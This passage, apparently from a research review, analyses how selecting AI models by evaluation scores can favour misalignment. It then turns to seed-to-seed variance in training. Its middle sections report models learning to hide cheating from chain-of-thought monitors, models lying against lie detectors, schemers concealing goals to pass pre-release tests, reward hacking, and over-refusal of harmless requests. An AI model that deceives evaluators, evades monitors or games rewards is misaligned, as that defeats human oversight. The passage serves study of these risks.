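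Developers don't know in advance whether they are in this situation. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that all the ideas work and a 90 percent chance that none does, but the test's errors are still independent from model to model. A model that passes on the first attempt has a 50 percent chance of being aligned, as before. The chance falls to 10 percent if the pass comes after one failure and to about 1 percent after two, because each failure is evidence that none of the ideas works. If developers always continue until a model passes, they get an aligned model 10 percent of the time, which is no better than having no test.

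If the ideas succeed or fail together, the number of failed attempts is therefore important evidence. It doesn't matter in MacDermott's version, where a pass on the twentieth attempt is as good as a pass on the first. Developers can limit the harm from repeated attempts by deciding beforehand how many they will make and treating a series of failures as a reason to change their approach.

Models from different seeds or checkpoints of the same training setup are usually more alike than models trained in different ways, so they will often share the same serious flaw. Testing one checkpoint of a run after another until one passes therefore mostly increases the chance that a flawed model passes by mistake.

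### Choosing the top scorer and learning from earlier scores

Developers often keep the highest-scoring candidate rather than the first one that passes. Whether this is better or worse depends on which models get the very highest scores.

Suppose the scores of aligned and misaligned models follow bell curves of the same width, spaced so that a pass mark halfway between them gives MacDermott's 90 percent accuracy. If 10 percent of candidates are aligned, the top scorer among 16 is aligned about 71 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for the first candidate to pass. Even a perfect test would reach only 81 percent, because some pools of 16 contain no aligned model.

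The result changes if a few models exploit a flaw in the test. Suppose 1 percent of candidates are misaligned models that get a perfect score this way, and no other candidate scores as high. Under threshold selection, about 6 percent of accepted models are exploiters, however many candidates developers have to try. If developers keep the top scorer, the chance of getting an exploiter rises from 15 percent with 16 candidates to 63 percent with 100, even though selection never changes any model's weights.

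Threshold selection also stops being random sampling when developers use earlier results to decide what to try next. MacDermott acknowledges that real validation works this way, but says overfitting to validation data is usually a much smaller problem than overfitting to training data. Revealing less about earlier results limits the bias, as it does with the Ladder. *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Smith, 2017) reviews general theorems that show this.

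If developers see only "pass" or "fail" and stop at the first pass, up to 20 attempts can produce only 21 different sequences of results, which reveal at most 4.4 bits of information. If they see a score out of 500 each time, 20 attempts can reveal up to 179 bits. Reading the failed answers reveals even more. A team that rewrites its training data after each failure to remove whatever the test flagged is in effect training against the test by hand.

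However, feedback can also improve the candidates. A failure may show that a whole training method is bad, and dropping that method raises the proportion of aligned models among later attempts. Ignoring that evidence to keep the attempts random would waste expensive runs. The danger is that developers fix only the behavior the test can detect.

### Training objectives are proxies too

Critics of a sharp line between training and testing point out that training already uses imperfect measures of good behavior. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* gives the example of post-training that rewards answers a human or AI judge rates highly. Both the judge and a test that developers save for the end are proxies, or stand-ins, for what the developers want. According to the essay, the test's usefulness depends on how closely its failures correlate with those of the proxies used in training.

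With MacDermott's numbers, if 10 percent of misaligned models pass the final test, half of the accepted models are aligned. If training has taught misaligned models to satisfy a similar judge and 50 percent of them pass, that share drops to 17 percent. If they all pass, it drops to 9 percent, slightly below the base rate, because the test still rejects a tenth of the aligned models.

Keeping a good proxy out of training also has a downside, since training on it might raise the proportion of aligned models. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an accepted model is aligned are the odds before testing multiplied by the test's likelihood ratio, which is how much more often aligned models pass than misaligned ones. In MacDermott's example, the odds before testing are 1 to 9 and the likelihood ratio is 9, which gives even odds. If training on the test made it useless for detection but raised the proportion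 of aligned models to 60 percent, developers would do better by training on it. If the proportion stayed at 10 percent, they would do much worse.

Experiments described in the 2026 essay show that both outcomes can happen. OpenAI researchers trained a model on coding tasks and penalized it when a monitor saw signs of cheating in its written reasoning. The model learned to cheat without revealing it in that reasoning. The research organization FAR trained models against lie detectors that read their internal activity. When the detectors caught fewer than about 70 percent of lies, reinforcement learning produced models that lied more than 85 percent of the time. When the detectors caught more than about 80 percent, or when there was a strong penalty for drifting from the original honest model, the models lied less than 25 percent of the time.

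MacDermott's pessimism about training therefore depends on his assumption that the test is easy to evade. A test that is hard to evade may be worth training on, though developers would then need a different test to check the result. Even a test kept out of training can mislead developers, since a model that recognizes it may behave well in order to be chosen.

### Does random search find the same networks?

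Researchers have also compared selection and gradient descent directly, using a procedure called guess-and-check. A program fills a network with random weights, checks whether it classifies every training example correctly, and tries new weights until it does. This is threshold selection without gradient descent. If it finds the same kinds of network as gradient descent, the test a network has to pass matters more than the method used to find it.

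The relevant measure is generalization, which is how well a network that fits its training examples does on new ones. Under the "volume hypothesis," most weight settings that fit the training data also generalize well, so gradient descent needs no special tendency to find settings that generalize.

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues tested a closely related idea. In their main experiment, networks with two hidden layers of 1,024 units, or about 1.9 million weights, learned to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. They used gradient descent to train up to a million such networks, each from a different random start, on the same 10,000 images. They then recorded each network's answers on 100 test images. Of the roughly 10³⁰ possible patterns of answers, a few tens accounted for 90 percent of the trained networks.

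Guess-and-check would never finish with 10,000 training images, so Mingard and colleagues estimated its results with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that matches random networks exactly only when their layers are infinitely wide. The same few patterns dominated in the estimate and under gradient descent, and their estimated probabilities were usually within a factor of ten of their frequencies under gradient descent. The average test error was 1.61 percent for the estimate and 1.88 percent for gradient descent. The researchers concluded that the network's design accounts for most of its tendency to generalize and that the training method has smaller effects.

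Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, ran guess-and-check and reported test accuracy comparable to gradient descent's. The networks had somewhat more than 10,000 weights and learned to separate two kinds of image from only 2 to 32 examples. Larger training sets were impractical because a random labeling fits n examples with probability 1/2ⁿ, which is about one in 4 billion for 32. The researchers compared the two methods among networks with similar loss, adjusted for the size of their weights. They acknowledge in their slides, *Loss landscape is all you need*, that gradient descent would do much better without this grouping, because most of the networks found by guessing had higher losses.

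Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced much of the apparent similarity to a poor choice of starting weights. Chiang and colleagues drew the weights from a range so wide that the loss became tiny as soon as a network classified the training examples correctly. The gradients then almost vanished, and training effectively stopped. When trained on 16 images of zeros and sevens, these networks averaged 83.6 percent accuracy on new images, compared with 82.8 percent for guess-and-check. With standard starting weights, gradient descent reached 96.3 percent.

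Peleg and Hein also ran gradient descent on networks that guess-and-check had already found. These networks classified every training image correctly, but further training raised their average accuracy on new images from 82.5 percent to 95 percent. Threshold selection accepts a typical network among those that pass, while gradient descent can keep changing a network after it passes. The further changes helped in this experiment, but in MacDermott's example the same ability to move among passing models lets a misaligned model hide its flaw.

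Peleg and Hein's networks ranged from about 200 to 102,000 weights. Widening the layers by adding units improved the results of gradient descent but hardly affected guess-and-check. Adding layers generally made guess-and-check worse, while gradient descent got worse or stayed about the same. Depth may have a different effect in other settings. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves that in matrix factorization, a simplified setting in which layers are matrices multiplied together, guess-and-check generalizes worse as width increases but better as depth increases. It also proves that guess-and-check is inferior to gradient descent when the layers are wide enough.

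The amount of training data may explain some of the disagreement. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) studied networks with 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each limited to two values. They replaced guess-and-check with the Wang–Landau algorithm, a method from physics that takes a random walk through weight settings and steers away from combinations of training and test accuracy it has already visited often. This let them estimate how many settings fit all the training data and how accurate most of those settings are on new images. The longest calculation took 645 hours.

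With 30 handwritten digits to learn from, the smallest network would reach 28.5 percent accuracy by random sampling, while it reached 55.9 percent with gradient descent on small batches. With 600 digits, the figures were 75.0 and 81.7 percent, so the gap shrank from 27.4 points to 6.7. For every network on both image datasets, the gap was smaller with 600 examples than with 30, though it didn't always shrink between 300 and 600, and it never disappeared.

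The trend suggests that the search method matters less when networks must fit more data. However, a network with 152,000 two-valued weights fitted to 600 images is very different from a language model, and these experiments measured accuracy, not alignment. Developers also choose among models that gradient descent has already trained, so their candidates differ from one another far less than networks with random weights do.

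## Theory: which traits evaluation scores favor

When developers select a model for its score, they also keep its unmeasured traits. Unmeasured traits that tend to accompany high scores will be more common among the selected models than among all the candidates.

### How selection shifts an unmeasured trait

Suppose candidates differ in how much they flatter users, nobody measures this, and flattery has correlation ρ with the selection score across the pool. If both are normally distributed and linearly related, a candidate that scores z standard deviations above average will, on average, be ρz standard deviations above average in flattery. The highest-scoring of K candidates has an average z of κ, the number from the winner's curse formulas, so its flattery averages ρκ standard deviations above the pool's mean. For ρ = 0.3 and K = 16, the shift is 0.53 standard deviations, and the winner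 has about a 71 percent chance of flattering more than the average candidate.

Animal breeders use the same calculation. *Genetic parameters and potential of reducing tail and ear damage in pigs* computes the response in the selected trait as the intensity of selection times the accuracy of the measurement, then multiplies this by the genetic correlation to get the response in another trait. For AI models, κ is the intensity and the square root of the reliability is the accuracy. In the earlier example with a reliability of 0.2, the accuracy is 0.45, so a trait that correlates with true quality at 0.67 shifts by 1.77 × 0.45 × 0.67, or 0.53. Random noise in the score therefore weakens selection on unmeasured traits too.

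Selection can favor a trait that doesn't raise the score if the trait is correlated with one that does. *Floral signals evolve in a predictable way under artificial and pollinator selection* applies Lande's equation to plants. The equation splits each trait's response to selection into a direct part and an indirect part that comes from its covariance with other selected traits. If the runs that learn mathematics best also produce terse models, selecting on mathematics will favor terseness.

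If ρ is zero, this model predicts no shift in the trait on average, though a particular winner may still have an unusual amount of it by chance. Selection can't shift a trait that is identical in all candidates, such as a flaw they all inherit from pretraining.

Small shifts can add up over several stages of development. If each of four stages produced new variation of the same size and preserved the earlier shifts, a shift of 0.53 standard deviations per stage would total 2.1. But later training may erase some of that total.

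The formula can fail badly for rare traits that produce extreme scores. In the earlier example where 1 percent of candidates exploited a flaw in the test, the top scorer among 100 was an exploiter 63 percent of the time. If exploiters score 4 standard deviations above the average of the rest, the correlation between exploiting and scoring is 0.37, and the formula predicts that the top scorer will be an exploiter only about 10 percent of the time.

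### What capability scores favor

A capability score reflects real skill, familiarity with the test format, luck with the questions, and any flaws in the grader that the model exploits. Suppose these four factors independently account for 40, 20, 30 and 10 percent of the variance among 16 candidates' scores. If the scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, the winner leads the average by about 3.5 points, of which 1.4 come from skill. Testing the winner on fresh questions removes the 1.1 points from luck, but the points from format and exploits remain unless developers also change the format and the grader.

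Benchmarks often measure something other than what their names suggest. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared the rankings of 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Capability benchmarks with different labels, such as reasoning and knowledge, often agreed as closely as benchmarks with the same label. In some cases, a shared format, such as multiple choice, mattered more than a shared subject. Rankings by accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, resembled rankings on reasoning tests more than those on other bias tests. A developer who chose models by BBQ accuracy might therefore be selecting for reasoning.

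*Safetywashing* (2024) describes a way to check for this problem. The method combines several capability benchmarks into one score, weighted to capture the most variation between models, then correlates that score with each safety benchmark. Desai and colleagues report that many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with it.

However, these studies compare models from many developers, and the open models in Desai's sample range from 0.5 billion to 685 billion weights. General skill varies widely across such a group, which can make otherwise unrelated scores rise together. It varies much less among 16 seeds of one model, so the correlations there could be weaker or even have the opposite sign. Developers therefore need the value of ρ for their own candidates.

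### What safety scores favor

A model can do well on a safety test because it has good values, because it refuses many requests of all kinds, or because it recognizes the test. In *SSP-Bench* (2026), models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.836. The Qwen 3.5 models scored 98 to 99 percent on safety but answered only 78 to 84 percent of harmless borderline questions. If the same correlation held among 16 candidates, the one with the best safety score would refuse harmless requests at a rate about 1.5 standard deviations above average.

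Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, found almost no such relationship across 21 open models. The correlation between refusing harmless requests and complying with harmful ones was −0.032. On one benchmark, Airavata-7B refused 40.7 percent of harmless requests but complied with 11.7 percent of harmful ones, while Qwen-2.5-7B did each less than 1 percent of the time. Several models almost never complied with harmful requests, which left little variation in compliance to correlate with refusal. The two studies also used different models and prompts, so neither gives a value of ρ that developers can assume for their own pool.

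Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. It can raise a safety score without making the model safer in use. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) cites an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which suppressing this recognition reliably increased misbehavior.

*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) simulates repeated selection on an imperfect alignment test. Each simulated model holds a set of "beliefs," each with an effect on the test score and a true value to the world. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if it raises the score but has negative true value. If score effect and true value are normally distributed around zero with correlation ρ, the initial share of deceptive beliefs is 1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/(2π). This is 25 percent for ρ = 0 and still about 10 percent for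 ρ = 0.8.

Models with higher scores then contributed more copies to the next generation. When ρ was 0, deceptive beliefs ended up at 34.7 percent on average, and when it was 1, they disappeared. Stronger selection mainly made the population settle faster and had little effect on the final share.

In a version with three clusters of beliefs, a deceptive cluster supplied 10 percent of the beliefs, and the final deceptive share was about 32 percent. The increase overstates the effect of selection, because beliefs from the other clusters could also count as deceptive. When Eicher let beliefs change at random between generations, scores rose much further, and stronger selection slightly lowered true value. Harmful beliefs could also spread when they were activated alongside beliefs that scored well.

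Improving the test's correlation with true value reduced deception but also lowered scores. On its own, adding questions aimed at common deceptive beliefs lowered true value in Eicher's simulation. Combining both measures with random changes reduced deception and raised true value without significantly lowering scores. Each belief has a fixed value, and these values are added together, so the simulation illustrates how correlated selection works but can't be used to estimate how common deception is in real models.

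### Why noisy scores favor erratic candidates

Selection can favor a trait that has no correlation with the score. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (Emelianov, Gast and colleagues, 2020) studies two groups with the same distribution of true quality but different amounts of noise in their measured scores. If a decision maker selects fewer than half of all candidates by score, the noisier group is overrepresented. Its scores are no higher on average, but a larger share of them are extremely high.

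In a hypothetical pool of 16 candidates, 8 are steady, with score noise of 1 point, and 8 are erratic, with noise of 3 points. True quality has a standard deviation of 1 point in both groups. The highest scorer is erratic about 89 percent of the time, and its true quality is on average only 0.6 points above the mean. Choosing the top scorer from the steady group alone would raise that to 1.0 points.

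Emelianov and colleagues note that the noise may come from the evaluator or from the candidate's own variability. For example, an AI model's results on long tasks might vary widely between attempts. Developers who select that model because of one lucky result may end up with a less consistent product. Averaging repeated attempts reduces this noise, and shrinkage, which discounts noisier scores more heavily, corrects for what remains.

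Emelianov and colleagues prove that when decision makers select many candidates, taking the same proportion from each group raises the average quality of those selected. A developer releasing a single model can't do that, but can compare noise levels before choosing.

### Filtering on safety or adding it to the score

Developers who measure both safety and capability can reject candidates below a safety threshold and keep the most capable of the rest, or they can pick the candidate with the highest weighted sum of the two scores. Plant breeders call these methods independent culling and index selection. *Long-term comparison between index selection and optimal independent culling* found that index selection did at least as well overall, and better when breeders set the culling threshold poorly. But breeders who use index selection are more likely to pick plants that are exceptional in one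 trait and average in another.

Suppose 16 AI candidates vary independently in safety and capability, and developers can measure both perfectly. The table gives the winner's average lead in standard deviations.

| Method | Capability lead | Safety lead | Chance of below-average safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum with equal weights | 1.25 | 1.25 | 6% |
| Sum with capability weighted three times as much | 1.68 | 0.56 | 28% |
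| Keep the safer 8, then maximize capability | 1.42 | 0.76 | 10% |

The equal-weight sum has the highest combined lead, but it lets high capability make up for poor safety. That may make sense for crop yield and plant height, but less so if a safety failure causes harm that no amount of capability can offset. A filter stops capability from making up for safety below its threshold, but it gives candidates that pass no further credit for safety. If safety and capability conflict, the winner will therefore tend to be close to the threshold. Keeping the safer 8 sets the threshold relative to the pool, so some below-average candidates pass whenever fewer than 8 of the 16 are above average. A fixed threshold would avoid this.

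Filtering on a noisy safety score also lets through some unsafe candidates, including any that score well because they recognize the test. Choosing the most capable of the candidates that pass then favors whatever traits correlate with capability in that group.

### The behavioral selection model

In December 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, proposed the behavioral selection model, a causal account of how selection shapes an AI's motivations. They define a cognitive pattern as a computation inside the AI that influences its actions. In their model, a pattern gains influence to the extent that the behavior it produces causes it to be selected, whether through reinforcement learning or through developers' choices. The outcome also depends on how likely each pattern was to arise in the first place, which they call implicit priors.

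A motivation is a pattern that favors actions it predicts will bring about a certain result. Mallen and Shlegeris use the term to predict behavior and don't claim that a network contains a distinct part for each motivation.

The main example is a coding model whose reward combines the number of software tests passed with a rating from a reward model. The model's actions affect its reward, and the reward determines which patterns influence its behavior once it is deployed. That influence can have longer-term consequences, such as giving the AI more power.

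A fitness-seeker aims for influence in deployment or for a close cause of it, such as reward. A schemer aims for a later consequence of that influence, such as long-term power, and seeks selection as a means to it. High reward can also come from a combination of narrower motivations, such as passing tests and pleasing the reward model. A model that simply follows instructions will be at a disadvantage whenever breaking them earns more reward.

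In a later clarification, Mallen stressed that these motivations can produce the same behavior in training but very different behavior in deployment. A model that cheats on coding tests may be pursuing reward in general, or it may have learned a few narrow habits. The first is more worrying, because a more capable version could find new ways to get reward, including taking control of the process that assigns it.

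Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay by Mallen, distinguishes several kinds of fitness-seeker. One kind pursues reward on the current episode (a set of actions that share a reward). Another pursues only the future reward credited to its current action. The two behave identically if training gives a single reward at the end. A third kind, the deployment influence-seeker, tries to remain in use even if it must give up reward. It resembles a schemer but seeks influence during deployment rather than decades later.

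### How testing before release changes the mix

Developers test models before releasing them and change their training if the results are bad. Mallen and Shlegeris argue that earlier discussions paid too little attention to this process. A model that maximizes reward in training may fail a test that developers kept separate from training, which puts it at a disadvantage.

Their example is an "honest test," which credibly offers a model high reward for doing something harmful or unproductive. A pure reward-seeker will accept, even if it knows that developers will then reject or retrain it. A deployment influence-seeker will refuse in order to be released. A schemer will usually refuse too, because it needs to be deployed to pursue its longer-term goal.

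In a hypothetical pool of 100 candidates, 50 have the intended motivations, 40 are reward-seekers and 10 are schemers. A test rejects 90 percent of the reward-seekers and 10 percent of the other candidates. On average, 45 well-motivated models, 4 reward-seekers and 9 schemers pass. The share of misaligned models falls from 50 to 22 percent, but the share of schemers rises from 10 to 16 percent. If the pool had instead contained 80 reward-seekers and 20 schemers, 69 percent of the models that passed would be schemers.

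The same test can make the average accepted model safer and the remaining misaligned models harder to detect. A single round of testing doesn't turn reward-seekers into schemers, but retraining after failures might. According to Redwood Research, a reward-seeker trained on honest tests may just learn not to believe the offer. The essay recommends that developers avoid overfitting to their tests and investigate why a change in training improved the results. It warns that competition could push developers to keep training until the warning signs disappear.

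*Are AIs more likely to pursue on episode or beyond episode* reaches a similar conclusion about models that pursue reward. Some might care about reward beyond the current episode and hide this during training so that developers don't change it. Testing before release favors these models, while training probably favors models that care only about the current episode. For near-future systems, the essay gives a 55 percent chance to models that care only about the current episode, 25 percent to models that care about later reward and hide it, and 20 percent to models that care about later reward but don't hide it. These percentages are the author's judgments and apply only to models that pursue reward.

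### Objections to the model

Much of a language model's behavior may come from pretraining instead of selection. Mallen and Shlegeris acknowledge that current language models often finish reinforcement learning without discovering ways of cheating that would have earned more reward. Selection can't favor behavior that never occurs. Their theoretical model allows for this through its implicit priors, but its predictions then depend on quantities that nobody knows how to measure well.

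Arguments about these priors go in both directions. Many different long-term goals could lead a model to scheme, which seems to make schemers more likely, but how much this matters depends on how likely training is to produce each goal. *Fitness-Seekers* argues that schemers need an extra step of reasoning, from their long-term goal to the need for selection. If training never exercises a schemer's ability to abandon reward when that would serve its goal better, the model may lose that ability and become a fitness-seeker.

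The order of events in training may also matter. Suppose a model tries a crude form of cheating early on, gets penalized, and never tries a subtler form that would have succeeded. Its final motivations then depend on that early accident. Mallen and Shlegeris say their causal model would be of little help if such path dependence were strong, because it treats training as repeated versions of one typical episode. If path dependence is strong, seeds could matter a great deal, since they help determine which accidents happen.

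Mallen later clarified that the original account should have put more emphasis on reflection. An AI that thinks about its goals may revise them, and this could be the main source of its motivations. *Fitness-Seekers* suggests that reflection would tend to replace short-term goals with long-term ones, partly because a model with a goal like "maximize current reward" has little reason to preserve it. AIs that share memories or learn during deployment could also pass motivations to one another after developers have finished testing, so the motivations measured before release may not last.

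Current models may also be too inconsistent to work strategically toward being selected. A schemer has to distinguish tests from real opportunities, and each mistake risks exposure. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on episode or beyond episode* doubts that near-future models will be good at hiding their goals from training. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes the misalignment of current models as still somewhat incoherent, though increasingly similar to fitness-seeking. It considers fitness-seekers safer than schemers in many ways.

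Apparent scheming in a test may have another cause. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* proposes that models may act misaligned to please the researchers studying them. Rejecting such models might select against sycophancy without changing how common real schemers are.

### What measuring internals could change

If a schemer and a well-motivated model behave identically on every test, no behavioral score can separate them, but a measurement of their internal activity might. Mallen and Shlegeris call selection based on such measurements white-box selection. They argue that it is harder for a model to deceive deliberately, because a model has little control over how its low-level computations look. Suppose developers in the 100-candidate example add an internal detector that rejects half of the remaining misaligned models and 10 percent of the remaining well-motivated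 ones. If the detector's errors are independent of the first test's, the share of schemers among accepted models falls from 16 percent to about 10 percent.

If developers train against an unreliable detector or test many candidates with it, a model can fool it without trying to deceive anyone. Selecting on internal measurements can favor unmeasured traits, just as selecting on behavioral scores does.

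## Repeated runs: how much performance depends on the seed

Researchers measure how much the seed matters by training a model several times, changing only the seed, and comparing the results. The spread of those results is the run-to-run variance. It combines real differences between the models with noise in their scores, and only the real differences make choosing among seeds worthwhile.

### What changes between runs

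A new seed usually changes both the initial weights and the order of the data. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, varying either one alone produced most of the spread in loss seen when both varied. The models in that experiment had 300 million weights and losses of about 3.6. When both varied, the standard deviation was 0.0082, only about 0.2 percent of the loss.

Models with nearly the same loss can still make different mistakes. The same researchers averaged the predictions of models that differed only in their seeds. Three such models together had a lower loss than the researchers predicted for a single model of unlimited size trained on the same data. Averaging would barely have lowered the loss if the models had been nearly identical.

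One source of randomness makes runs differ nearly as much as two do. Each training step starts from the result of the last, so small differences grow, and once two runs have diverged, a second source adds little variation. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) changed a single bit in the starting weights of image classifiers, and the resulting runs disagreed as much as runs with different seeds. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, confirmed this but found that it depended on how long the networks trained.

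Hardware alone can introduce tiny perturbations into a run. Chips that add many numbers in parallel don't always add them in the same order, which changes the rounding. *Variance-Adaptive Muon* (2026) repeated eight language-model runs with the same seed and settings, and the losses differed from the originals by up to 0.0029. Fixing the seed therefore doesn't guarantee an identical model unless the software also makes every calculation repeatable.

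The effect of the initial weights also depends on the training method. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, trained image classifiers from initial weights of different average sizes. With plain gradient descent at a low learning rate, test accuracy varied by 26.5 percentage points across those sizes, although every network fit its training data almost perfectly. With Adam, a method that adapts the step size for each weight, accuracy varied by 4.3 points. A well-tuned version of gradient descent eliminated the difference. The size of the initial weights is a hyperparameter, not a seed, but the result suggests that run-to-run variance measured with one training recipe may not apply to another.

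Some projects use a separate seed to decide which documents enter the training data. In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026), models with 1.34 billion weights had a standard deviation of 0.41 points across training seeds and 0.26 across data-selection seeds. At 3.33 billion weights, it was 0.09 across training seeds and 0.45 across data-selection seeds. Each figure comes from only three runs, so the change in which seed mattered more may be chance, but a team that varies only the training seed could miss the larger source of variation.

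Evaluation adds noise even when the model stays the same. A model that picks tokens partly at random can give different answers to the same question. Researchers can mostly prevent this by always taking the most probable token, but the choice of test questions still adds noise.

### Repeated pretraining runs

Van der Wal and colleagues did fifty pretraining runs on models with 14 million to 410 million weights, and accuracy was mostly consistent across seeds. Only two runs, both at 410 million weights, were more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. They were also the only runs with loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the loss during training.

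The outliers' weights showed signs of trouble long before their scores fell. Van der Wal's team computed statistics such as the average size and variance of the weights at each checkpoint, then divided each run into phases using a hidden Markov model, a method that sorts a sequence of observations into a few underlying states. Stable runs passed through the states in order, while the two outliers returned to earlier ones. But the team needed the checkpoints up to about step 120,000 of 143,000 to predict final performance reliably, which is too late to save much computation by stopping a bad run.

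Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, used five of the ten seeds at each size to track how similar the models' predictions were. They measured the KL divergence between the probabilities that two models gave to the next token, and found four phases:

- Until about step 16, the models give every token nearly the same probability, so they resemble one another.
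- From step 16 to 256, they learn how common each token is, regardless of context, and their predictions converge sharply.
- From step 256 to 2,000, they start to use context, each in its own way, and diverge sharply.
- After step 2,000, they slowly converge again.

The models' loss fell throughout, so in the third phase they grew less alike even as each improved. In the last phase, larger models converged faster, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started. Models came to agree on frequent words and on function words such as "the," but on rare words they ended further apart than at the start. These results come from a sample of only 4,662 tokens of mostly English text.

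In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten much larger models, with 7 billion weights each, on 210 billion tokens, varying only the initial weights. The table shows the results on six benchmarks, in percentage points. The last column shows the uncertainty in one model's score due to the limited number of questions, calculated from the paper's 95 percent margins of error.

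| Benchmark | Questions | Mean score | Standard deviation across seeds | Standard error of one score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA (cause and effect) | 100 | 78.8 | 2.15 | 4.23 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 164 | 11.9 | 1.11 | 2.03 |
| ARC-C (science) | 1,165 | 39.7 | 0.80 | 1.40 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 6,511 | 29.1 | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 10,042 | 70.1 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
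| TriviaQA (facts) | 11,313 | 42.7 | 0.45 | 0.42 |

The seeds' scores mostly differed by less than the standard error because all ten models answered the same questions and probably made many of the same mistakes. Comparing two models by their separate margins of error is therefore often too cautious.

The question format also affected the spread across seeds. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, the models averaged 25.9 percent, near chance, when they had to name the letter of the right answer, with a standard deviation of 0.57 points. Comparing the probabilities they gave to the full text of each answer instead raised the average to 37.5 percent and lowered the standard deviation to 0.22 points.

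Madaan and colleagues also recommend scoring models by the probability they assign to the right answer, because this gives a much higher ratio of average score to standard deviation across seeds. A high ratio alone is weak evidence, since a measure that barely changes between good and bad models would also have one. Their finding that such scores usually rose more steadily during training is better evidence.

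Differences between seeds can be small compared with the effect of better data. *ReScraper* (2026) compared two ways of cleaning web text by pretraining five 400-million-parameter models on the output of each. The average benchmark scores were 0.154 and 0.142, with standard deviations of about 0.004. The worst model in the first group beat the best in the second, so a single run of each would have given the right ranking.

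A single run can be misleading about a more specific skill. Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, studied whether language models benefit from a short warm-up on artificial sequences such as nested brackets. Earlier researchers had attributed the benefit of such warm-ups to grammar. Yamaguchi and colleagues repeated one comparison with three seeds, using models with 3 billion weights. The warm-up improved general benchmark performance with every seed, but it raised scores on a grammar test with some seeds and lowered them with others.

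### Repeated fine-tuning runs

Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model, usually on a much smaller dataset. Zhou, Savova and Wang fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a 2019 language model, with five seeds on each of 13 tasks (*Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, 2025). The table shows seven of the tasks. Agreement is how often two models gave the same answer, averaged over all pairs of seeds.

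| Task | Mean accuracy (%) | Standard deviation (points) | Agreement (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 92.0 | 0.07 | 96.0 |
| QNLI (whether a sentence answers a question) | 94.5 | 0.16 | 96.8 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 85.1 | 0.24 | 94.8 |
| WiC (word meanings) | 68.4 | 2.83 | 79.1 |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 79.0 | 12.21 | 76.2 |
| COPA (cause and effect) | 73.2 | 12.83 | 67.6 |
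| RTE (whether one text implies another) | 69.6 | 18.22 | 71.8 |

The largest figures probably reflect runs that failed outright. For example, if four MultiRC runs scored 85 percent and one scored 55, the mean would be 79 and the standard deviation 12. Discarding failed runs is a worthwhile form of selection and doesn't require a precise test.

Small datasets don't fully explain the instability. The correlation between the amount of training data and the standard deviation was only −0.25, and results on MultiRC varied widely despite its relatively large dataset. No seed was consistently best across tasks, not even 42, which some practitioners believe is lucky.

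The seed can also make a large difference in recent models. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned models to reason in Greek and spent several weeks building new datasets because accuracy wasn't improving. They then trained one configuration three times with different seeds. The scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 percent, a larger difference than any they had measured from changing the data or training recipe.

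The low-scoring run scored 35.6 percent on logic, compared with 56.2 and 54.0 percent for the other two. It also failed to give its answer in the requested format 41 percent of the time, compared with 10 and 3 percent. Kirouane and Petrocheilos attribute swings like this in logic scores mainly to a change in how readily a model answers "unknown" instead of "true," rather than to a loss of reasoning ability. All three models reasoned in Greek, the main behavior they were trained for, even though their accuracy varied.

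With a standard deviation of 4.4 points, they calculate that a team would need about 11 seeds per method to have a 90 percent chance of detecting a 6.3-point difference, and about 40 to detect a 3.2-point difference. But the standard deviation is a rough estimate from only three runs, and the calculation assumes that scores follow a bell curve, which may be wrong if runs occasionally fail.

### Whether a lucky seed is really better

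In *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021), Picard trained an image classifier with 10,000 seeds on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories. Accuracy ranged from 89.01 to 90.83 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.23 percentage points. Picard concluded that some seeds are intrinsically better than others, and warned that researchers could mistake a lucky seed for a better method.

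The highest and lowest of 10,000 draws from a bell curve are typically about 3.85 standard deviations from the mean. That would give a range of 1.77 points here, close to the 1.82 that Picard found, so the range itself isn't evidence of unusually good seeds. It also doesn't show how much of the variation came from the particular test images.

Picard also tried 50 seeds on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, and found a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. Those runs started from pretrained networks, so the seed affected only the last layer's initial weights and the order of the data. Picard acknowledged that the CIFAR-10 networks were less accurate than the best networks of the time and that better training might reduce the variation.

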